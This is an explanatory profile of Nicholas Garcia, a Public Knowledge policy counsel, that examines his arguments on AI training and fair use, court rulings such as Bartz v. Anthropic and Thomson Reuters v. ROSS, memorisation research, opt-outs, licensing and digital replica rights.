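# Nicholas Garcia of Public Knowledge and his work on copyright, generative AI and open models

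## Who is Nicholas Garcia, and how did he come to work on AI policy?

Nicholas P. Garcia, also credited as Nick Garcia, is an American lawyer who works on technology policy in Washington, DC. He is Senior Policy Counsel at Public Knowledge, a nonprofit that campaigns for free expression, an open internet and access to creative works. He previously prosecuted cybercrime and fraud in the Bronx. He has argued that US copyright law mostly allows developers to train AI systems on existing works, that the public benefits from models anyone can download, and that governments should build their own AI. He has made most of these arguments with colleagues, in documents issued under Public Knowledge's name.

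Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or video after learning patterns from large collections of existing material. They learn these patterns in training, which runs a model over a dataset and gradually adjusts the model's numbers, called weights, until its output fits the data better. The weights determine how the model behaves, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it. Training datasets usually contain copyrighted works, and assembling a dataset means copying them. Fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission, is therefore important. Judges apply it case by case and weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market.

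### Public Knowledge and the work of a policy counsel

Public Knowledge turned twenty in 2021. That year its president, Chris Lewis, told a House subcommittee that the group had spent those two decades testifying before Congress and filing comments with federal agencies, including the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and internet networks (*Testimony of Chris Lewis*, 2021). Axios called the group a leading progressive voice on media and technology, and singled out its work on antitrust, broadband and net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike (*Chris Lewis named CEO of Public Knowledge in D.C*, 2019). The group took up AI later, and its website now lists "Trustworthy AI" and "Copyright Reform" among its eight issues. Telecoms remain a large part of its work. In October 2026, Krishnan reported that it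 was hiring broadband staff as it pressed for affordable service and stronger consumer protection (*Public Knowledge Expands Broadband Team*).

A policy counsel at such a group is a lawyer who mostly addresses regulators and legislators. The main work is writing public comments, which are submissions to a government agency that has asked for views before it issues a report or makes rules. The agency publishes its questions, and anyone may answer by a deadline. Many proceedings also have a second round, in which each side can file reply comments disputing what the others filed. A lawyer can also start a proceeding by petitioning the agency to decide how existing law applies. Policy counsels present the same positions to a wider public through press statements, articles and panels.

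The cover of a filing lists the people responsible for it, but not which parts each person drafted. Garcia's name on a cover is good evidence that he worked on the document and stands behind it professionally, but much weaker evidence that any particular idea in it was originally his.

### Fordham, Georgetown and the Bronx

Garcia has a BA in philosophy from Fordham University in New York, an MA in ethics and society from Fordham's Center for Ethics Education, and a law degree from Georgetown University Law Center in Washington. These details come from the fullest account of his career, a biography on the website of the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers that has hosted him as a speaker. The society says speakers usually supply their own biographies, and an older version of Public Knowledge's staff page has nearly the same text, so both probably repeat Garcia's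 own account.

Garcia first encountered the field at Georgetown, where he was a student attorney in the Communications & Technology Law Clinic, a course in which law students do supervised legal work for real clients. He was also a legal intern at Public Knowledge. His biographies list no other technology policy work before he joined the staff.

Garcia's main earlier job was as an Assistant District Attorney in the Bronx, where he worked in the Investigations Division. According to his Federalist Society biography, his cases there ranged from cybercrime and fraud to large-scale theft and organised crime. The cybercrime cases gave him some contact with technology, but through criminal law rather than copyright or network regulation.

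Garcia probably joined Public Knowledge in July 2021 or soon after. His biographies have no dates, but the archive of the group's *News & Commentary* runs from newest to oldest. The notice welcoming him as Policy Counsel is three places above the group's reaction to the White House order on competition, which President Biden signed on 9 July 2021. The earliest dated filing with Garcia's name on it is from 2 March 2022.

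### Telephones, broadband and privacy

That first filing concerned VoIP, which carries voice calls over an internet connection. *Petition for Declaratory Ruling That Facilities-Based Interconnected VoIP and Nomadic Interconnected VoIP* (Feld, Garcia and Burke, 2022) asked the FCC to declare VoIP a service under Title II of the Communications Act, which covers "common carriers", companies that must serve the public on fair terms, as the old telephone companies had to. Six other organisations joined, including the Communications Workers of America and a national association of state consumer advocates. The legal theory, according to Public Knowledge's press release, was that Congress wrote a definition of telecommunications in 1996 that did not depend on any one technology so that people who moved to newer kinds of telephone would keep their protections.

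Broadband was Garcia's main subject in this period. *Nicholas P. Garcia*, an early biography hosted by the National Council on Aging (NCOA), describes his focus as net neutrality and the availability and price of broadband. On 20 April 2023 he was one of five Public Knowledge staff on *Implementing the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act* (Feld, Guice and colleagues, 2023), a long reply comment about digital discrimination, meaning unequal access to broadband along lines such as income or race. Congress had ordered the FCC to write rules against it within two years of November 2021. Internet providers wanted those rules narrow, and AT&T argued that the FCC could not use its ordinary enforcement powers because the new section stood apart from the rest of the Communications Act. Feld, Guice and colleagues replied that Congress would hardly order an agency to write rules and take complaints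 while leaving it unable to act on either.

Their case was weaker when they asked the FCC to protect groups that Congress had not listed, including LGBTQ+ people and people with disabilities. Opponents pointed out that one part of the statute invites the FCC to add factors, while the part that lists the protected groups does not. Feld and colleagues answered that the word "including" before the list means the list is not exhaustive, which is a reasonable reading. But they conceded that there was little research on discrimination by internet providers against LGBTQ+ customers. They reasoned instead from discrimination elsewhere in public life, and added that a precautionary rule would have no downside.

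In the same filing, Feld and colleagues called for the FCC to set up an Office of Civil Rights, borrowing their reasoning from an FCC working paper about economists. They reasoned that specialists scattered across departments come under pressure to support whatever their managers have already decided, whereas in a unit of their own, other specialists judge their work and expertise builds up.

Garcia also worked on privacy. The Benton Institute's *Nicholas Garcia* page, which lists work credited to him, includes an announcement of comments that Public Knowledge and a Yale Law School clinic filed with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The two groups wanted the commission to move past "notice and choice", under which a company may do almost anything its privacy policy discloses. They proposed replacing it with limits on how much data companies collect, a right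 for people to see data about themselves, and civil rights protections.

### The July 2023 comment to the White House

On 7 July 2023, eleven weeks after the digital discrimination filing, Public Knowledge responded to a request from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for public comment on national AI priorities. The office advises the president and makes no binding rules of its own. Garcia was listed first on the response, and his co-authors were a senior policy analyst, a senior policy counsel and the group's competition policy director. Public Knowledge had already published a policy paper on AI regulation in 2018, before Garcia joined, and had filed comments on AI accountability with a Commerce Department agency in June 2023.

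In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, Garcia, McPherson and colleagues (2023) wanted two layers of AI regulation. The first was existing agencies. Employment, housing and consumer finance regulators had begun applying old rules to hiring software, tenant screening and automated credit decisions. The authors supported this, since discrimination by a computer is still discrimination, but said the agencies would need more staff, more technologists and perhaps new legal powers. They preferred relying on these agencies to drawing up a single list of "sensitive domains" like the one in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, because any such list covers some things needlessly and misses others. The White House's initial list, for example, had left out communications networks.

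The second layer was a central AI regulator. Garcia and his colleagues wrote that Congress must either greatly expand an existing agency's jurisdiction or create a new agency. Most of the design came from the 2018 paper. The regulator would support the sector agencies, protect public values when government buys AI, draw AI practitioners into the civil service, find gaps in the law and coordinate international policy. By 2023 Garcia and his colleagues also wanted it to have the power to make and enforce rules, under an explicit duty to serve the public interest. They did not say whether Congress should expand an agency or create one, or what the rules should require of a company training a powerful model.

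They also claimed that leading companies would warmly welcome such a body, and named OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Their own notes only partly support this. In the passages they quoted, Microsoft calls for a new government agency, but Google asks for sound government policy without mentioning an agency.

Much of this applies telecoms thinking to AI. The telephone petition also bases a legal duty on what a service does, whatever the underlying technology, and the case for gathering AI experts in one place closely resembles the April argument for an Office of Civil Rights. Garcia is the only person whose name is on all three filings. That isn't enough to credit him with the ideas, since much of the AI proposal predates him, but he was plainly working with them when he changed subjects.

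The comment opens with the question of how to weigh speculative dangers against present ones. By then hundreds of AI scientists and public figures had signed a statement treating extinction from AI as a serious risk. Garcia and colleagues thought that artificial general intelligence (AI with human-like abilities in all areas) and a superintelligence whose goals differ from ours were both unlikely but would have enormous consequences. They accepted that government needs to reduce existential risk and should have safeguards in place before the technology gets ahead of it. But they argued that such high stakes tend to draw attention away from other problems, and that a rogue machine is easier to picture than a biased screening tool. They therefore wanted government to work on existential risks and present harms at the same time. They added that money spent on present harms would also improve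 long-term understanding of the technology.

Few people on either side of that debate would object to doing both. The hard part is dividing limited staff and money, and the comment offers little help with that. It called the extreme outcomes improbable without giving an estimate or an argument for one, and someone who thinks them fairly likely would want a very different division. The point about shared benefits holds for some work, such as methods for auditing what a model does. It is harder to see how enforcing housing law against a screening company would help anyone control a system more capable than its makers.

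In the other sections, Garcia and colleagues asked for a federal privacy law, partly because it would govern what personal data goes into training. They warned that generative AI makes disinformation cheaper to produce and harder to detect. On copyright, they wrote that most training on protected works would "likely fall under the fair use umbrella", but cautioned that such findings depend heavily on the facts. They also wanted creators to have tools for keeping their work out of datasets. They thought copyright was a poor way to protect creative jobs and had more faith in unions, citing the Hollywood writers then on strike. They compared access to AI with access to electricity, telephones and the internet, and suggested a "public option", a large general-purpose model that a democratically accountable body would fund and govern. Public Knowledge returned to the training question in a comment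 to the US Copyright Office later that year.

### Senior Policy Counsel

In summer 2024 Public Knowledge promoted Garcia to Senior Policy Counsel, to work on emerging technologies, including AI, and other intellectual property issues. Lewis said he would be "leading the collaboration" among the group's experts on AI. That coordinating role fits the record of jointly signed filings. Lewis also praised his thinking on decentralised web technologies and on public AI, meaning AI infrastructure that is open to all, answerable to the public and maintained as a lasting public good. Outside Public Knowledge, Garcia is a founding organiser of the Public AI Network, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nick Garcia* page.

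Late in 2024 he appeared on a Federalist Society video panel, *Is AI Woke, in What Ways, and Should We Worry?* According to the notice, the panel would consider whether political bias is inevitable in models that learn from internet text, which tends to reflect dominant cultural views, and whether the law should guard against such bias as it does against bias toward minorities. The other panellists were Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Curt Levey, president of the Committee for Justice, a conservative legal group. Kenneth Marcus of the Brandeis Center, a civil rights organisation, moderated. Levey posted the details on 1 December in *Federalist Society Webinar* (2024). The society released a recording, but there is no published transcript from which to report what Garcia said. His nearest written position is in the 2023 comment, where he and his co-authors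 traced bias in AI to the human-made data behind it and doubted that a purely technical fix could exist. However, they were writing about racism and misogyny and did not discuss political slant.

Library Futures, an organisation that works on libraries' rights in digital material, lists him as Senior Policy Counsel in its 2026 Research Network on its page *Nicholas P. Garcia*. Public Knowledge used the same title early in 2026 when it announced that Hispanic Tech & Telecommunications Partnerships had chosen him for one of its Tech Innovadores awards, for work on digital equity, with a reception in Washington on 10 February. That announcement is the most recent datable confirmation that he holds the job.

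## Why does he argue that training AI on copyrighted work is lawful?

Garcia's fullest legal argument is a comment to the US Copyright Office dated 30 October 2023. He wrote it with Meredith Filak Rose, a Senior Policy Counsel at Public Knowledge, and they filed it in the organisation's name. The Office was studying how copyright law applies to AI and had asked when training on protected works without permission would be fair use. Garcia and Rose answered that existing law allows such training. They accepted that "flaws in design and execution" could make a particular system infringe, but thought the technology itself was lawful.

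Garcia and Rose split the building of an AI system into stages, because different parties often carry them out and each stage raises its own copyright question. Someone assembles a dataset, a developer trains a model on it, and a company deploys the model by connecting it to software that takes requests and returns outputs. Garcia and Rose defended the copying that goes into a dataset as fair use. They argued that training infringes no right, and would be fair use even if it did. They wrote much less about deployment.

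### Datasets

Garcia and Rose relied mainly on the Google Books litigation. Google scanned huge numbers of books without permission so that people could search them, and showed users only short snippets. The court found that this was highly transformative, meaning that it put the books to a new purpose, and that the snippets did not replace the originals. Garcia and Rose argued that a training dataset is similar because each work contributes very little to it and nobody downloads one to read the books or look at the pictures. They also relied on *Sega v. Accolade* (1992). Accolade copied Sega's software to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console, and the court allowed the copying because it was a step towards new games.

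The Google Books comparison works well for LAION-5B, an image dataset that Garcia and Rose cited, because LAION-5B is an index of web addresses and contains no pictures. It works less well for Books3, which *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) describes as a notorious torrented collection of nearly 200,000 books. Google won partly because it kept the full texts to itself, whereas anyone with a copy of Books3 has the full texts.

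Garcia and Rose assumed that datasets mostly come from publicly accessible material, and did not discuss piracy. This omission became important in June 2025, when Judge William Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors against the maker of the Claude models. According to Mass Law Blog's *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawyer's account of that year's rulings, Alsup held that training on the books was fair use but that Anthropic was liable for building a library of millions of pirated works. So their defence of datasets needs a condition about how the developer got its copies. The ruling does fit another of their points, that a developer's handling of its training data should not affect how the law treats the finished model.

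### Training as reading

Copyright gives owners a limited list of exclusive rights, including the rights to copy, distribute and adapt a work, but reading is not among them. Garcia and Rose compared training to reading a book or listening to music. They argued that the model takes ideas, abstractions and functional elements from a work, which copyright does not protect, and that the result is "a new, non-derivative construct". On this view, a court need not consider fair use, because there is no infringement to excuse.

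A computer, however, cannot process a file without copying it. Garcia and Rose called this copying transitory and said that training does not inherently require lasting copies. That may be true, but developers usually make lasting copies. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, note that the defendants in the training lawsuits concede that their training data contain copies and defend the copying as fair use. Alsup and the judge in a parallel case against Meta also decided the training question under fair use.

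Courts have been more receptive to the argument that a model is not a derivative work, the legal term for an adaptation. Lemley and Cooper report that judges dismissed claims that models were derivative works in suits against Meta and against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. However, those claims relied only on the developer having trained the model on copyrighted material, not on any particular work being recoverable from it.

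### What four gigabytes can hold

Both the reading analogy and the fair use fallback rely on the factual claim that the work "is not reproduced or stored in the model". Garcia and Rose supported this claim by comparing the weights of Stable Diffusion, which take up 4 GB, with the smallest version of its training dataset, LAION-2B, which holds about 80,000 GB of images. They wrote that no amount of compression could fit the images into a model 20,000 times smaller.

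This is a good answer to the artists suing Stability AI, who had described training as a way of storing the images in compressed form. But it only limits how much a model can store per image on average. Copyright claims are about particular works, and a low average doesn't rule out a copy of any one of them. LAION-2B has roughly two billion images, so each takes up about 40 kilobytes, and the weights have room for about two bytes per image. If 1% of the weights, or 40 megabytes, held only copies of particular images, they could hold a thousand at full size. The ratio would still be 1 to 20,000, and almost none of the two billion images would be stored. Text needs even less space. *The Great Gatsby* is 270,870 characters long, about a quarter of a megabyte, so a 4 GB file could hold more than ten thousand novels of that length.

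Garcia and Rose also argued that an ideal model could not reliably reproduce anything from its training data. This is a goal for developers, and real models can fall short of it.

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight language models (models whose weights anyone can download) on 200 books from Books3. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book, a token being a word or part of a word, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Then they moved ten characters along and repeated the test, through the whole book. They counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would get all 50 right only about 0.5% of the time, because the probabilities multiply. As a check, they ran the same test on books published after the models' training and found almost no memorised passages except copyright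 notices and popular quotations.

On average, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages sampled from Books3, but it had memorised effectively all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. For about 43% of *Harry Potter*, the model had at least a one in two chance of continuing the text exactly, and the researchers generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book starting from its first few words. Most of the 200 books showed little or no memorisation in most models. For example, no model had memorised as much as 0.4% of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta.

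The storage claim is therefore wrong as a general statement about models, but the weaker claim that models do not keep most of the works they learn from has held up well. Garcia and Rose were writing before this study and mainly about an image generator. One of the study's authors, Mark Lemley, is a Stanford law professor who has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic. Garcia and Rose cited his earlier article on "fair learning" in support of their overall view.

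Closed commercial models can memorise books too. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered long passages from some of them, although most of their experiments yielded 10% of a book or less. Some of the higher figures are unreliable. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticised a paper reporting that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Its method counted matches as short as five words, when the usual minimum is about 37, and its prompts may have revealed some of the text. Cooper, who wrote partly because current and prospective plaintiffs wanted to cite the paper, also pointed out that a model can memorise a book without becoming a substitute for buying it.

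US courts have not yet decided whether a model that has memorised a work is legally a "copy" of it. Lemley and Cooper describe two European rulings from 2025 that reached different conclusions. A Munich court found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, while the High Court in London found that Stable Diffusion, Garcia and Rose's example, was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. The Copyright Office has said that anything contained in a model's weights is a fixed copy, though Lemley and Cooper say no case supports this. They expect American courts to ask how easily someone can extract the work from the model. Garcia and Rose would be right about most books under that test, but wrong about *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B.

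### The four fair use factors

If a court did apply fair use to training, Garcia and Rose thought the developer should win. So far two federal judges in northern California have reached that result. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* two days after Alsup's decision. But Ahmed and colleagues note that neither group of authors showed that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books, so neither ruling settles what happens when a plaintiff does show this.

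On the purpose of the use, Garcia and Rose argued that developers copy works to extract patterns and build something new, and do not offer the works themselves to readers. This is their best-supported point, since both judges found training highly transformative. The Copyright Office was less sure in its pre-publication report on training of May 2025, which does not bind courts. The Office accepted that training will often be transformative, so Mass Law Blog probably makes the report sound harsher than it is when it writes that the Office doubted that training is transformative and counted its commercial purpose against it.

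The nature of the work usually favours fiction writers and artists, because the law protects creative works more strongly than factual ones. Garcia and Rose replied that this matters less in training, where the aim is to extract patterns and the expression is incidental. However, patterns and expression are hard to separate that cleanly.

A model learns to write well from how good writers express things, and Chhabria observed that its performance depends on the quality of the material it learns from. Developers would have much less use for novels if they wanted only facts and ideas.

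On the amount taken, Garcia and Rose conceded that developers may use entire works. They argued that this is acceptable because the finished model "retains nothing of the training data", much as Google scanned whole books but showed only snippets. The argument therefore fails wherever a model has memorised a work. Cooper and colleagues add that the problem is greater for models that companies sell or release. Courts are lenient about copies that stay inside a system as a step towards something else, but these models are themselves the product.

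Garcia and Rose gave the effect on the market only two sentences, writing that models do not replace the works they train on and may enhance the market by offering new ways to interact with content. Chhabria's opinion is the most serious challenge to this. He reasoned that a model can harm authors without copying a line of their prose, by letting people flood the market with competing books at almost no cost. Someone who would have bought a lesser-known thriller buys a generated one instead. He called this market dilution, and thought it would make training without permission illegal in most cases. Meta won because the thirteen authors had not raised the theory in their complaint and had no real evidence for it, while Meta had data showing no effect on their sales.

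Alsup had rejected the same theory. He compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also produces competing writers and which copyright does not prevent. Garcia and Rose's comparison with reading is very similar. Chhabria called Alsup's comparison "inapt" because a schoolchild cannot help one person produce millions of books.

Elsewhere in the same comment, Garcia and Rose had warned that generative AI lets entertainment companies "flood an already-crowded market with low-cost alternatives". They saw this as a problem for labour law, competition policy and the social safety net and, as in the White House comment, not for copyright. There is a good legal argument for that view. Copyright stops rivals from copying an author's expression but has never stopped them from writing different books, and Chhabria acknowledged that no earlier case was quite like this one.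 Still, the statute requires courts to consider the effect of the use on the market for the work, and does not limit this to harm caused by copies. Authors who bring good sales data could win on this factor, and the 2023 comment contains little that would answer them.

Authors also claim a second harm, the loss of licence fees that developers would have paid. Mass Law Blog reports that the Copyright Office took this claim seriously, partly because AI companies had begun signing licensing deals. The usual objection is that the argument is circular, since an owner could claim a lost fee for any use, including uses that everyone agrees are fair.

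### The ROSS decision

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use ruled against the developer, ROSS Intelligence. ROSS wanted to build a search engine to compete with Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in a court opinion. ROSS's contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, using thousands of these headnotes to frame the questions. The finished system answered users with passages from court opinions, which are not under copyright.

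Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled for Thomson Reuters in February 2025. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*, he found that purpose and market effect favoured Thomson Reuters and that the other two fair use factors favoured ROSS. Ballard Spahr (2025) quotes his view that an effect on "a potential market for AI training data is enough". The Third Circuit upheld his decision on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used its material for a very similar purpose.

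The ruling against ROSS flatly contradicts Garcia and Rose's claim in the 2023 comment that case law protects preliminary copying for the purpose of learning, even when the end purpose is commercial and competes directly with the copyright holder. ROSS copied to teach its system and drew its answers from public court opinions, but it still lost. The case also weakens their use of *Sega*. IPWatchdog's *Revised Fair Use Ruling Finds No Transformative Use in Developing AI Search Tool* (2025) reports that Bibas reconsidered the earlier rulings on this kind of intermediate copying, which concerned computer programs. Accolade had to copy Sega's code to find out how the console worked, whereas headnotes make it easier to write legal questions but aren't necessary.

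However, the ruling leaves room for generative AI. Montgomery-Reeves noted that ROSS's system was not generative and created no new expression. A developer can argue that a model able to write on any subject has a much more transformative purpose than a search engine built to replace its source. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect the court's reasoning to be tested almost immediately in pending AI cases. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sides with rightsholders. Authors are divided, though, and Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. The Third Circuit's decision carries more weight than the Anthropic and Meta rulings, which came from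 trial judges and do not bind other courts.

### What "theft" could mean

In January 2026 nearly 1,000 artists signed an advertisement in the *New York Times* that called generative AI "theft — plain and simple". Garcia and Luke Hogg of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, replied the next month in *Copyright and AI Policy Needs Precision, Not Panic* (Hogg and Garcia, 2026). They asked what exactly the companies had stolen. If the complaint is about scraping public data, they wrote, the questions are about consent, access controls and data security. If it is about training, the questions are whether the use is transformative and whether it substitutes for the original. If it is about outputs, the questions are how often models reproduce protected work and which remedies would stop that without banning legitimate tools.

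They saw the Anthropic ruling as a model of this approach because Alsup separated how the company got the books from what it did with them. In their words, "how you got a book" and "did you learn something from it" are different questions. This is a fair reading of the decision, and with it they concede something to the artists, because the judge did not excuse Anthropic for taking millions of books from pirate sites, the conduct that most resembles theft.

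The artists have a better case than their slogan suggests. Developers copied whole works because the writing in them was valuable, and built commercial products that can compete with the people who wrote them. Human readers also learn from books, but they usually buy or borrow them, and none of them can produce a million books afterwards. Bibas made the argument for payment in the ROSS case, writing that people who build useful things "earn the right to be paid accordingly", as quoted by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Garcia's best reply is that ideas, styles and techniques have always been free for anyone to learn, and that charging for learning would give copyright owners control over far more than their own expression. That reply is strong on training in general, but it does not cover pirated copies or books that a model can reproduce word for word.

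The 2026 article is also more cautious than the 2023 comment. Garcia and Rose had said that training needs no fair use analysis, but Hogg and Garcia treat fair use as the central question. Garcia may have changed his mind, or he and Hogg may have been describing how courts now handle the issue. Their list does not separately cover copies inside the weights, which exist even if no one prompts the model to produce them. They also discuss the Anthropic ruling without mentioning the Meta one, in which the judge ruled for the company but thought most training without permission would be illegal.

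## What protections does he propose for creators and for people's likenesses?

Most of Garcia's proposals for creators are in the October 2023 comment to the Copyright Office. Garcia and Rose started from the labour market, where creative workers earn less than average and are more often out of work, while the companies that buy their work are few and large enough to hold prices down. Copyright, they wrote, "cannot, and has never been able to, secure a living wage" for most creators, so adding more of it would not help. They did not explain why, but the reason is probably that most creators have little bargaining power. A novelist who has to accept a publisher's terms, for example, will probably have to sign over any new AI right as well.

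Besides competition policy, labour law and the social safety net, Garcia and Rose put a lot of faith in unions, as Garcia and his colleagues had in the White House comment. The Writers Guild of America had just used a strike to negotiate limits on how studios and writers use AI, and Garcia and Rose thought workers would usually notice harmful uses before government did. But they pointed out that in many creative fields, including fiction and music, workers count as independent contractors and cannot bargain collectively. Many of the people they were worried about therefore cannot use the remedy they praised most unless Congress changes the law, and they did not say how it should.

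### Opt-outs

Garcia and Rose still wanted creators to have some control over training, so they proposed an opt-out system, in which developers may train on a work unless its creator objects. Creators could object in advance with a machine-readable flag, much as website owners use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. A later objection would only stop further use, because developers generally cannot remove one work's influence from a model without retraining it. Garcia and Rose rejected an opt-in system, in which developers need permission first, because they thought it impractical for so many works and wanted sharing to be the default.

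Garcia and Rose also said that the law should not require opt-outs, since this would give copyright owners more than their existing rights and burden fair use. Under their proposal, ignoring an opt-out would not be infringement. If it were, a few mistakes in a huge dataset could be ruinous, because US law lets courts award large fixed sums for each infringed work, and developers would in effect have to license everything. Yet they also called for "a separate system of enforcement and remedy". It is unclear what this system would enforce if developers have no duty to honour an opt-out.

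The two positions are compatible if the duty comes from a developer's own promise. A developer that publicly adopted an opt-out standard and then ignored it could face penalties under the standard's rules, or action by the Federal Trade Commission for deceiving the public. Garcia and Rose did not suggest this approach, and it would not cover developers that made no promise. Congress could also create a duty outside copyright law. Garcia and Rose wrote that "non-copyright-based systems" might be valuable, and their objection to expanding copyright would not apply to such a system.

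Voluntary signals have not worked very well so far. Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War*, an article about news publishers and AI companies, reported that over 88% of leading US news outlets were blocking AI crawlers, but that developers don't always respect the signals. It also described a judge's refusal to require Google to let publishers opt out of AI training without affecting their place in search results. Garcia and Rose had insisted on this separation because they didn't want opt-outs to affect search engines and web archives.

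Kochetkov (2025), in *Who Owns the Knowledge?*, argues that authors should have a right to refuse the use of their work for training, even where that use is fair use. European Union law already has a similar rule, which lets companies mine works for commercial purposes unless the owner has reserved the right. Developers of general-purpose models must also have a policy for complying with such reservations. Public Knowledge says the European system has had problems in practice. Even so, the system gives an author who objects a legal claim, which Garcia and Rose's proposal might not.

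### Publishing the training data

Creators also need to know whether a developer used their work. Garcia and Rose knew of no reliable way to tell this from a model alone, so they wanted developers to publish their full training datasets. Publishing the data would also let outsiders look for bias and privacy problems. They preferred this to written summaries and evaluations, which they thought small and open-source developers would struggle to produce. For sensitive or personal data, they would accept summaries, and they thought an expert regulator could audit the data confidentially.

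They opposed any duty to notify copyright owners, because it may be impossible to identify everyone who owns something in a very large dataset. Creators would instead have to search for their own work.

Publishing the data is easy for an index like LAION-5B, but publishing a collection of whole books like Books3 harms the authors whom disclosure is meant to help. Garcia and Rose made an exception for private data but not for collections of whole books. A public list of titles and sources would mostly solve the problem.

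Lawmakers have asked for much less. According to Kochetkov, California has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data since January 2026, and the EU requires a more detailed summary but lets companies describe private datasets in general terms. An author can't reliably use either summary to check whether a particular book is in the training data.

### Style and AI-assisted work

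The Copyright Office also asked whether the law should stop AI systems from imitating an artist's style. Garcia and Rose said no. They argued that artists have always imitated each other, and saw no reason to treat a computer differently. They added that passing off an imitation as the artist's own work is already illegal, and that neither courts nor the registration system could administer a right in something as vague as style.

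Garcia and Rose were more open to new protection for work that people make with AI. The Copyright Office holds that copyright does not cover the AI-generated parts of a work. They thought this legally sound but hard to apply to the many works that mix human and machine contributions. Applicants could document how they made a work, but many lack software that records the process. So Garcia and Rose suggested exploring a separate right lasting perhaps 5 or 10 years from publication, possibly renewable. Registration would be quicker and cheaper, and owners would need less proof of which parts came from AI. Owners could also claim limited damages through the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal.

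This fits badly with their account of the labour market. They expected large entertainment companies to gain most from generative AI in the short and medium term. A quick, cheap right would be at least as useful to a studio registering thousands of AI-assisted works as to an illustrator registering ten. They wanted creative workers to get most of the gains from AI, but their outline of the right includes nothing to ensure this.

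### Licensing and who gets paid

The Human Artistry Campaign organised the January 2026 advertisement that called generative AI theft and urged AI companies to negotiate licences. The campaign is a coalition of artists' groups and trade bodies, including the Authors Guild and the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record labels. In their reply, Hogg and Garcia argued that if Congress treated training as theft, it would benefit the companies with the largest catalogues to license and the AI companies that could afford to negotiate, while small publishers, independent labels, startups and working artists would lose out. They were open to "all forms of compensation" but opposed mandates that would "turn the entire internet into a toll road".

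The 2023 comment had also called a licensing model undesirable and referred readers to its answer to the Copyright Office's Question 13 for the reasons, but it contains no answer to that question.

News publishers expect licensing to work much better than this. Public Knowledge's article quotes a witness at a 2024 Senate hearing who wanted Congress to declare that training is not fair use. The witness predicted that a market would then develop, as it had for music and film, with collective organisations to simplify licensing. These organisations are the best answer to Hogg and Garcia, because a small developer could sign one agreement instead of thousands and an individual writer would not need a lawyer. Real Simple Licensing, a recent scheme, lets publishers attach terms to their content and includes a collective body to negotiate and collect royalties.

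Some evidence suggests that creators want this. Kochetkov reports that a British government consultation drew over 11,500 responses, of which 88% supported mandatory licensing and 3% supported the government's preferred opt-out. He thinks this looks like a public mandate. But people choose whether to answer a consultation, so the result probably reflects how strongly creators feel more than it reflects public opinion.

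The deals so far support Hogg and Garcia's prediction about who gets paid. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the owner of the *Wall Street Journal*, is worth $250 million over five years. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for posts that Reddit's users wrote. Public Knowledge counted more than 100 deals covering over 700 news brands, including a growing number of small publishers, but the money goes to companies. It said the benefits still need to reach journalists, among others.

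Companies have made licensing deals without a mandate. Voluntary licensing has already favoured large rightsholders and large AI companies, so avoiding that outcome can't be a reason to prefer it to a mandate. The cost to small developers is the better argument against a mandate, and Public Knowledge also worries about that cost. But the group wrote that the number and size of the deals undermine claims that licensing is worth little to creators or too cumbersome to run.

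Individual book authors have done better from a lawsuit. Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (*The Rio Times*, 2026). At that rate it covers about half a million works, from a library of millions of pirated copies. The payment is for piracy, not training, so it fits Hogg and Garcia's view that enforcing existing law against specific wrongs can help creators. Authors whose books a developer obtained lawfully receive nothing from it.

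### Digital replicas and the NO FAKES Act

Garcia has been less consistently opposed to new rights over voices and faces. In 2023 he and Rose wrote that state laws on digital replicas, which are computer-made imitations of a real person's voice or likeness, were a patchwork and mostly protected people whose likeness had commercial value. They "broadly" supported an individual right against replication by generative AI. They also thought a federal right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their identity, could be a strong tool against exploitation and disinformation. They warned that much would depend on whether people could sign the right away, how long it lasted and when platforms would be liable for uploads. They also wanted protection for anyone whose AI-generated character happened to resemble a stranger.

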